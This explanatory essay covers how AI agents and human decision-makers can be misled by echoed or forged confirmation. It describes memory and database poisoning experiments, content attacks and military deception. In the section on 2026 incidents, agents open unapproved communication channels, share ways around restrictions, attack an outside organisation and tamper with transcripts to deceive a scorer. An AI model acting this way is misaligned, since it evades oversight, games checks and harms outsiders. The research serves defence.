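In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied *self-consistent errors*. They took each model's preferred answer to a question, drew 15 more at random, and counted a self-consistent error if the preferred answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more.

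They then tested several error detectors on four models and two sets of questions. Each score in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
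| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier combined with one for a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Measuring variation between samples was often worse than guessing. Self-consistent errors don't vary by definition, while some correct answers do, so this detector can rank correct answers as more suspicious than the errors. The classifiers did better because researchers had trained them on examples with known answers, which the model didn't have when it answered.

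A 17th sample from the first model would add almost nothing, but the second model helps because it makes different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If the second model agreed with correct answers 80% of the time, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 8 (0.8/0.096), and less if it sometimes gives the same wrong answer inconsistently.

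The choice of second model also matters. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the classifier's score rose from 0.825 to 0.836 with a smaller model from the same family and to 0.879 with a much larger one from another family. These are old models answering short factual questions, so the error rates may not apply to current models. But no amount of sampling can reveal an error that appears in every sample, whatever the model's age.

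### False memories

An agent that stores what it reads can carry a falsehood from one session into the next. Security researchers call it *poisoning* when somebody places false content in an agent's documents, databases or memory. Many defences screen new content for hidden instructions, such as a command to ignore earlier orders, so they can miss a false statement that contains no instructions.

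Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the effect of false memories on Aegis, a memory system made by his own company. For each of 120 questions about past conversations, he added three invented exchanges that were worded like the question but gave a wrong answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false exchange gave the number as 15. The system's screening had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories. They made up 1.2% of the stored memories, and the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

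The text alone doesn't show whether "15 playlists" or "20 playlists" is correct. Karunanidhi argues that a screening program could detect the wrong answer only if it already had the right one, which would make the memory unnecessary. He tested only one system, but this reasoning doesn't depend on which screening program the agent uses.

Aegis also records the channel through which each memory arrived. This is useful information from outside the text, but it doesn't show whether the memory is true. When the system searches for relevant memories, it adds a weighted trust score to a weighted measure of similarity to the question. A false memory from an untrusted channel beats a genuine one from a trusted channel if its advantage in similarity exceeds

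0.7 × (weight on trust) / (weight on similarity).

With the original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the threshold was 0.175, below the false memories' advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no significant effect. With weights of 0.35 and 0.45, the threshold rose to 0.544 and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But when Karunanidhi tested these weights with no false memories and with the genuine evidence coming through an untrusted channel, they kept all of that evidence out of the search results. Accuracy was 4%, compared with 86% without the trust score. He suggests limiting the share of untrusted memories in each search result instead, but hasn't tested this.

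The false memories in his experiment were deliberately simple, and a more determined attacker could probably do better.

### General suspicion

Telling a model to be more sceptical doesn't solve the problem if the model has no way to tell which information to doubt. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave models access to a database describing a company's software. They had added a false record of a function that protects against a common type of attack. When they asked directly whether the software had this protection, nine models accepted the false record in all 269 completed trials. In three models, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55% when they asked for an open-ended security analysis instead, so the wording accounts for part of the result.

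The researchers then asked three models to review their own assessments critically and consider whether any data might be unreliable. Each model raised doubts equally often whether it had been given the false record or clean data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 mini in 96.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%.

In these results, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1. With 30 trials per model, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but not one large enough to make the method reliable. Telling the models to verify all tool outputs independently had no measurable effect. They acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and then accepted the false record.

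A specific warning worked much better. When the researchers named the false function and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it, the models rejected it in 97% to 100% of trials with real tools. But an agent can ask this question only if it already suspects that record. A model that dropped any record its user questioned would also do well on this test, so the high rejection rate doesn't prove that the models recognised the forgery. Models can also adopt answers they have correctly rejected in a separate check, so even a sound warning may not change what an agent does.

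### What the checks still catch

Most sensor faults don't depend on what the agent expects, so consistency checks can detect them. If a fault triples the typical noise in the buoy's sensor, the squared residuals rise to about 5.4 times their expected size, and a chi-square test will detect the fault within a few readings. Checks also catch attackers who know too little to imitate the expected readings. If someone replaces the readings with those of a buoy 10 metres away, the first residual shifts by more than six standard deviations. Similarly, comparing several samples from a language model is a good way to detect errors that it makes only some of the time.

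A contradiction shows an agent that at least one report is wrong, even if the agent can't tell which. In one of Karunanidhi's tests, the search returned the genuine memory along with the false ones for 99% of questions. An agent that looked for conflicts could have noticed, for example, that its memory contained two different numbers of playlists. But it could not have identified the correct number by choosing the one that appeared more often, because there were three false exchanges and perhaps only one genuine one.

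A second source with its own access to the facts can do more than a consistency check. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool that searched the software's actual code, which didn't contain the protective function described in a false record. All three models had always accepted the record without this tool. With it, two never accepted the record, and GPT-5 mini accepted it in two of eight valid trials. The models usually pointed out the conflict and recommended an investigation. However, the test was small, the contradiction was unusually clear, and an attacker who could also change the code could remove the conflict.

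Chattopadhyay and Mitra use contradictions between sensors in the same way. Their method divides the sensors into groups, makes a separate estimate from each group, and raises an alarm if the estimates differ too much. In simulations, it was up to 75% more likely to detect an attack than an earlier method that needed some sensors known to be safe. Their method assumes a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls at once. An attacker who controls all of them can make every group agree.

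A passed check can justify more confidence in a sensor without protecting against a skilled attacker. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its sensor is honest, a 9% chance that it is faulty and a 1% chance that a skilled attacker controls it. Honest and skilfully forged readings pass a check 95% of the time, and faulty ones pass 10% of the time. After a pass, the probability of an honest sensor rises to about 98%, because a fault is now much less likely. The probability of an attack also rises slightly, to about 1.1%, and an attack is now more likely than a fault.

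## Deciding whether an echo is an attack and what to do

An echo gives an agent no reason to hold its belief more firmly, whether an attacker forged the echo or a well-meaning blogger copied the belief. But the two cases call for different responses. A blogger will repeat the agent's right and wrong guesses alike, while an attacker can choose which beliefs to confirm and can turn against the agent when the most is at stake. An agent that finds an echo should therefore also estimate how likely it is that someone arranged it.

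### What an attacker gains by agreeing

If an agent already holds a false belief that suits an attacker, the attacker only has to keep the agent from discovering the error. For example, if a customer thinks a supplier's valves withstand 200 °C when they actually fail at 150 °C, the supplier can confirm the belief, and the customer may then cancel the test that would have revealed the error.

Agreement can also raise an agent's confidence past the threshold at which it acts. Suppose a company installs a valve only once it is 95% sure, so at 70% it waits. If it then receives two forged test reports and assigns each a likelihood ratio of 4, its odds rise from 7:3 to 112:3, or about 97%, and it installs the valve.

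An attacker can make a false statement more believable by surrounding it with true ones. A forged data sheet might repeat nineteen facts the agent already knows and add one falsehood about temperature. The agent checks the nineteen, finds them correct and trusts the twentieth. But a forger can copy true facts as easily as an honest manufacturer can state them, so the matches are almost no evidence of who wrote the sheet.

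An attacker may also agree with an agent for a long time to earn trust that he can exploit later. The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a manual on battlefield deception, gives an example from 1943. The British had routinely sent Mosquito bombers to Berlin along one route, so the Germans had learned to expect a raid on the city when Mosquitoes flew that route, and until 17 August they had been right. That night the British sent eight Mosquitoes along it, which drew 203 German fighters to Berlin while 597 bombers headed for Peenemünde.

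A deceiver has to decide when to use such an advantage, because using it usually reveals it. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) examines this choice for double agents, broken codes and other means of surprise. Waiting for an important occasion may achieve more, but the enemy may discover the double agent first.

A simple example shows how long a deceiver might wait. Suppose a swindler can lie to an agent only once. The lie would earn him 50 in one month out of ten and 1 in the others, and each month there is a 10% chance that the agent exposes him before he can use it. If he waits for a big month, his expected earnings V satisfy

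V = 0.9 × (0.1 × 50 + 0.9V),

which gives about 23.7. He therefore has no reason to lie for 1, and his honesty in small months is no evidence of what he will do in a big one. Axelrod (2014) applied a similar model to cyber attacks and pointed out that defenders can use it too, to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker strikes.

### Reinforcing what an enemy already believes

Military planners have long preferred to confirm an enemy's beliefs. The US Army manual recommends this and calls it Magruder's principle, after a general in the American Civil War. Its main example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944. Hitler and almost all his senior military advisers thought the Allies would most likely land in the Pas de Calais, further up the French coast. The Allies knew this from decoded German messages and built an elaborate deception to strengthen the belief.

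Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, explains the principle by people's tendency to see what they expect, adjust their estimates too little, and explain away contradictions. A deception that reinforces an existing belief can therefore survive leaks and mistakes. In one case, the British tried to discredit one of their double agents with the Germans, hoping to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing he was loyal, however blatantly he behaved.

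The historical figures fit the principle but can't prove it. Heuer cites a study by Barton Whaley of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where planners attempted it, and they exploited the target's preconceptions in 79% of the cases. In the US Army's historical data, they did so in 110 of 131 cases, or 84%. These shares measure how often planners exploited preconceptions. Showing that reinforcing a belief works better than changing one would require comparing the success rates of the two. The manual reports that surprise was more likely when a deception matched what the enemy believed, but historians probably pay more attention to deceptions that worked.

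Deceivers can misread agreement as well. The Allies also ran a deception aimed at Norway, and concluded that it had succeeded when decoded messages showed that German troops were staying there. According to the manual, Hitler kept the troops there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny". He would have kept them there anyway, so their presence was almost no evidence that the deception had worked (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

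### False content without hidden instructions

Attackers can use false information against AI agents in the same way. Like the false memories in Karunanidhi's experiment, the information need not contain hidden instructions. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that an attacker can simply lie, leave out details or present only one side.

Suppose an agent is looking for a cheap flight, and a website offers tickets for £100 with a 90% refund after three days. The page contains no command, and an honest airline could have written the same words. It is an attack only if the refund offer is false, which is hard to tell from the wording. Schlichtkrull cites research in which even human experts did no better than chance at detecting malicious intent from wording alone.

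He tested 19 models on 60 invented cases in which a search returned a misleading document while an agent was working on a task. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for its user. The table shows how often five of the models passed the attack on.

| Model | No protection | With a fact-check | With a warning about the source | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
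| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 95% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |

All 19 models rejected more attacks after a warning about the source than after a fact-check of the content. Such warnings are therefore valuable, but attackers also have a reason to plant them about honest sources. The rates cover only attacks, so a model that excluded every document would score a perfect 0%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

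An attack by content is even easier if the falsehood fits what the model already believes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *PURPOSE* that poisoned documents built this way can pass checks for contradictions, and call for defences that also examine provenance.

### Echoes without an outside deceiver

An organisation can keep confirming its own view even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Heuer describes a review which found that, before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, US intelligence analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's instead of weighing the accumulated evidence as a whole. He adds that once analysts have put a view in writing, they and their organisation have an interest in keeping it. An early mistake can then become the standard by which they judge later evidence.

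A clearer case of circular reporting comes from AI agents. Twice in 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate when they had no approved way to do so. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the two incidents using published investigations and press reports. In one, agents made about 17,000 edits to a neglected programming wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. In the other, about 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking ability exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of them attacked an outside organisation.

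During that test, the agents inferred from the documentation that a scoring program would inspect their transcripts to check that they had solved the task legitimately. One agent asserted this, another confirmed it, and others acted on it. A scorer did exist, but it never made that check. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and investigators found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

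The agents also collected real evidence about the scorer by setting traps that it triggered and recovering part of the command that started it. But none of this evidence indicated whether the scorer would inspect their transcripts. On that question, the confirmations in the published record all repeated the same untested belief, so they increased confidence without providing any new evidence.

Any agent could post under any name, and some agents worried about impostors. About nineteen of them posted cryptographic keys so that others could verify who had written their messages. This helped with impersonation but did nothing to correct the false belief.

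As other messages appeared, the agent that had posted the first one concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Some had worked out the method independently, but the agent overlooked the influence of its own message.

Simon compares this with his earlier research on rumours that spread through WhatsApp after the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, when a military gag order cut off official news. The app didn't show who had first written a forwarded message, so people couldn't easily tell when two messages came from the same source. One rumour gained credibility because it was worded like an announcement by the army's spokesperson.

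The account of the 2026 incidents has gaps. Simon didn't have the full transcripts, and the original investigators warned that their automated tools may have overstated how well the agents coordinated. Nobody has published how often agents challenged a false claim instead of adopting it. But the record does show that error and deception can occur together, since the agents misled one another in good faith while some of them deliberately tried to deceive the scorer.

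### Signs of an attack

To tell an attack from an accident, an agent can first check who had access to its beliefs. A source can tailor its reports to a belief only if it knows or can guess that belief, so a tailored attack is unlikely if nobody else could have known what the agent thought. Access is only weak evidence of an attack, because everyone the agent talks to has some. A lack of access is less reassuring when the belief is easy to guess. For example, many people with a map could have guessed that the Germans expected a landing in the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest.

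A motive is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because somebody looking for a culprit can usually find one with a motive. A valve manufacturer gains from a favourable report whether the valve is good or bad, so the agent learns little from that gain. The agent learns more by asking who gains only if its belief is false, such as a competitor who would profit from an accident. Even then, the agent should be careful, because Heuer notes that people overestimate how far others follow a coherent plan and underestimate the role of accidents, blunders and badly executed orders.

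An agent should become more suspicious of a source that has been reliable on small matters and then gives a false report on an important one, as a patient deceiver would. But an innocent source may also change its behaviour when the stakes rise. An engineer who has casually agreed about minor parts may carefully examine one that could burst, and disagree for the first time. The agent can tell her from a deceiver only by checking the facts, which would show that her answer had become more accurate rather than less. Important questions may also be harder, so an honest source can get them wrong. If an honest source is wrong on 20% of them and a deceiver always lies about them, one false report has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of deception. This is fairly strong evidence, but the agent may not get it until the false report has done damage.

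The strongest sign is a detail that the agent never published. If a letter confirming the valve's rating includes a code that appears only in the agent's private notes, its author has almost certainly seen the notes or something derived from them. That doesn't prove malice, because a colleague may have forwarded the notes, or two programs may share a folder. The agents in the 2026 test could see one another's activity because their shared package store didn't separate its users. Suppose an attacker would include such a detail one time in five, and an innocent source would include it one time in a hundred because of a leak. The detail then has a likelihood ratio of 20. Its absence has a ratio of only about 0.8, since a careful attacker would leave it out.

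Impersonation, too, can happen innocently. One of the 2026 agents recorded that it had "accidentally impersonated" another.

The agent can combine signs by multiplying their ratios if the signs are independent. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability of manipulation. A motive with a ratio of 2 would alone raise this to 2%, and an unpublished detail with a ratio of 20 would alone raise it to 17%. Together they raise it to 29%. But if the agent has counted the unpublished detail, it shouldn't also count the source's access to the agent's notes, because the detail already implies access.

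### When a check is worth its cost

An agent doesn't have to prove an attack before it takes precautions. Suppose that acting on a report gains 10 if the report is sound and loses 200 if somebody has manipulated it. An independent check costs 5 and always catches manipulation. If m is the probability of manipulation, the expected values are

act at once: 10(1 − m) − 200m = 10 − 210m,

check first: 10(1 − m) − 5 = 5 − 10m.

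Checking is better when the expected loss it prevents, 200m, exceeds its price of 5, which happens when m is above 2.5%. The agent can also ignore the report, and doing so is worth 0.

| Probability of manipulation | Act at once | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 4.9 | Act |
| 2.5% | 4.75 | 4.75 | Either |
| 5% | −0.5 | 4.5 | Check |
| 17% | −25.7 | 3.3 | Check |
| 50% | −95 | 0 | Check or ignore |
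| 60% | −116 | −1 | Ignore |

An agent that starts at 1% needs only a sign about 2.5 times as likely from an attacker as from an innocent source to pass the 2.5% threshold. Such a sign would be far too weak to justify an accusation, since there would still be a more than 97% chance that the source is innocent.

If the check misses one manipulation in five, its expected value falls to 5 − 50m. Checking is then better than acting at once when m exceeds 3.1%, but ignoring the report is better still once m exceeds 10%. With a perfect check, that second threshold is 50%. If the attacker can pass the check at will, as he can with many self-consistency checks, the agent loses 5 by checking and gains no protection.

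Small decisions may not justify a check. If acting gained 1 or lost 20 and a check used up 5, the check would always use up more than acting could gain. The agent should then act on the report without checking it when m is below 4.8% and ignore the report when m is higher. An attacker who knows this could steal small amounts repeatedly or use small decisions to build trust. The agent can make this harder by using one check for many decisions that depend on the same report, and by checking some small reports at random.

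Schlichtkrull's proposed defence, automated fact-checking, has the same problem, because each extra search makes an agent slower and more expensive to run. He suggests that agents start with the most harmful claims, as human fact-checkers do when time is limited. He also suggests looking for existing fact-checks first, because misleading claims often recur. That will help less against a forgery tailored to one agent, because probably nobody has seen it before.

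### What to do with a suspected echo

The mildest response is not to count the report as new evidence. This works whether the echo is accidental or deliberate, and the agent doesn't have to accuse anyone. If the agent is unsure whether the report is an echo, it can give the report partial weight. According to Heuer, people find this difficult and tend either to drop doubtful evidence or to treat it as fully reliable.

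People also find it hard to discard evidence they have already used. In one experiment Heuer describes, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them at random that they had done well or badly. Participants kept these impressions of their ability even after the researchers explained that the feedback was meaningless. An agent can guard against this by recording its belief before it reads a report. If it later rejects the report, it can return to the recorded belief and withdraw any conclusions it drew from the report.

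If the decision justifies the effort, the agent should look for an independent channel. It should choose the channel itself, since a dishonest supplier may recommend a laboratory he controls. It can also look for evidence that ought to exist. A real laboratory test of the valve would probably have produced an invoice, a sample number and raw measurements. Heuer recommends this because people tend to overlook missing evidence. In another experiment he cites, even experts failed to notice that researchers had removed parts of a diagram showing how a system could fail.

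Delaying irreversible acts protects the agent while it investigates. The US Army manual advises deceivers to put off the actions that reveal their true plans until the last moment, so that the enemy has no time to recover. A target that can postpone its own commitment regains some of that time. It may also be able to commit in stages. Suppose the company in the decision example first buys 5% of the valves. This costs 1 in delay, limits the loss to 10 if the report is false, and reveals any manipulation. The expected value is

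9(1 − m) − 11m = 9 − 20m.

This is better than acting at once when m exceeds about 0.5%, and better than the independent check when m is below 40%. However, a swindler may send good valves for the trial and bad ones afterwards. The company can reduce this risk by having the whole order delivered, testing a random sample, and paying only if the sample passes.

The strongest response is to quarantine the source, which means the agent stops relying on its reports and re-examines every conclusion based on them. Strong evidence, such as a failed independent check or an unpublished detail with no innocent explanation, could justify this. The agent should keep the old reports, because they may show what the attacker wanted it to believe. It can also keep receiving new ones without acting on them, so the attacker doesn't learn that the agent has noticed the attack. If the source turns out to be honest,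 the agent can use its reports again.

Attackers can also exploit quarantine. Much as the British tried to discredit their own double agent, somebody could plant signs of manipulation in an honest source's reports to make an agent cut itself off from the only source that disagrees with it. Before quarantining a source, the agent should therefore check which sources it would have left.

### What suspicion costs

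People who look for deception often suspect the wrong information. Whaley identified ten cases in which detailed military plans reached an enemy before an attack. Five sets were fakes, and the enemy believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the enemy dismissed four of them as fakes. If the enemies had picked six of the ten sets to believe at random, the chance of a split this bad would have been about 1 in 42. Ten cases is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because forgers design plans to fit the enemy's expectations, while real plans may not fit them.

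The US Army manual describes one such mistake. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft got lost and made a forced landing in Belgium. The officers on board were carrying secret plans to attack Belgium and Holland, which they tried and failed to burn. The Belgian authorities concluded the plans were a trick because they couldn't believe the Germans would be so careless. In 1977, Israeli military intelligence made a similar error when it judged that Egypt's President Sadat had probably announced his visit to Jerusalem to hide preparations for an attack.

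Deception is also a hard theory to disprove, because a believer can explain almost any evidence as part of the plot. Heuer says this problem plagued the CIA when it tried to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, was a genuine defector.

Under probability theory, if a source's agreement is evidence of an attack, its disagreement must be evidence against one. Suppose an agent thinks a source has a 10% chance of being an attacker, and that an attacker would agree with it 95% of the time and an honest source 75% of the time. Agreement should then raise the probability of an attack to 12.3%, and disagreement should lower it to 2.2%. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average to the original 10%. An agent that becomes more suspicious whether the source agrees or disagrees has made an error, because it could have predicted the increase before hearing the report.

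An agent that trusts neither agreement nor disagreement is left with only its existing beliefs, which helps a deceiver who wants to preserve one of them. Heuer warns that greater alertness may make analysts dismiss the wrong evidence, because the reports they find suspicious will almost certainly be those that contradict what they think. Some of the 2026 agents warned others that newcomers might be "poisoned", but Simon doubts that the warnings corrected any errors, because they may have rested on the same false belief about the scorer.

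An agent can lose more by refusing to trust than by occasionally being deceived. In the decision example, suppose 1 report in 100 is manipulated. An agent that acts on all 100 gains 990 from the sound reports and loses 200 on the manipulated one, netting 790. An agent that checks every report nets 490. An agent that refuses to act on any report that could be false avoids deception but gains nothing.

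Heuer recommends listing several explanations, some involving deception and some not, before judging how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. A favourable letter about the valve might come from an honest laboratory, a supplier eager to please, somebody who copied the agent's wiki entry, or a forger. All four might send the same letter, so rereading it won't show who sent it. Asking for the raw measurements might, because the copyist has none and the forger would have to invent some that agree with a test the agent can repeat. Heuer suggests this method but doesn't report a test of whether it catches more deceptions.
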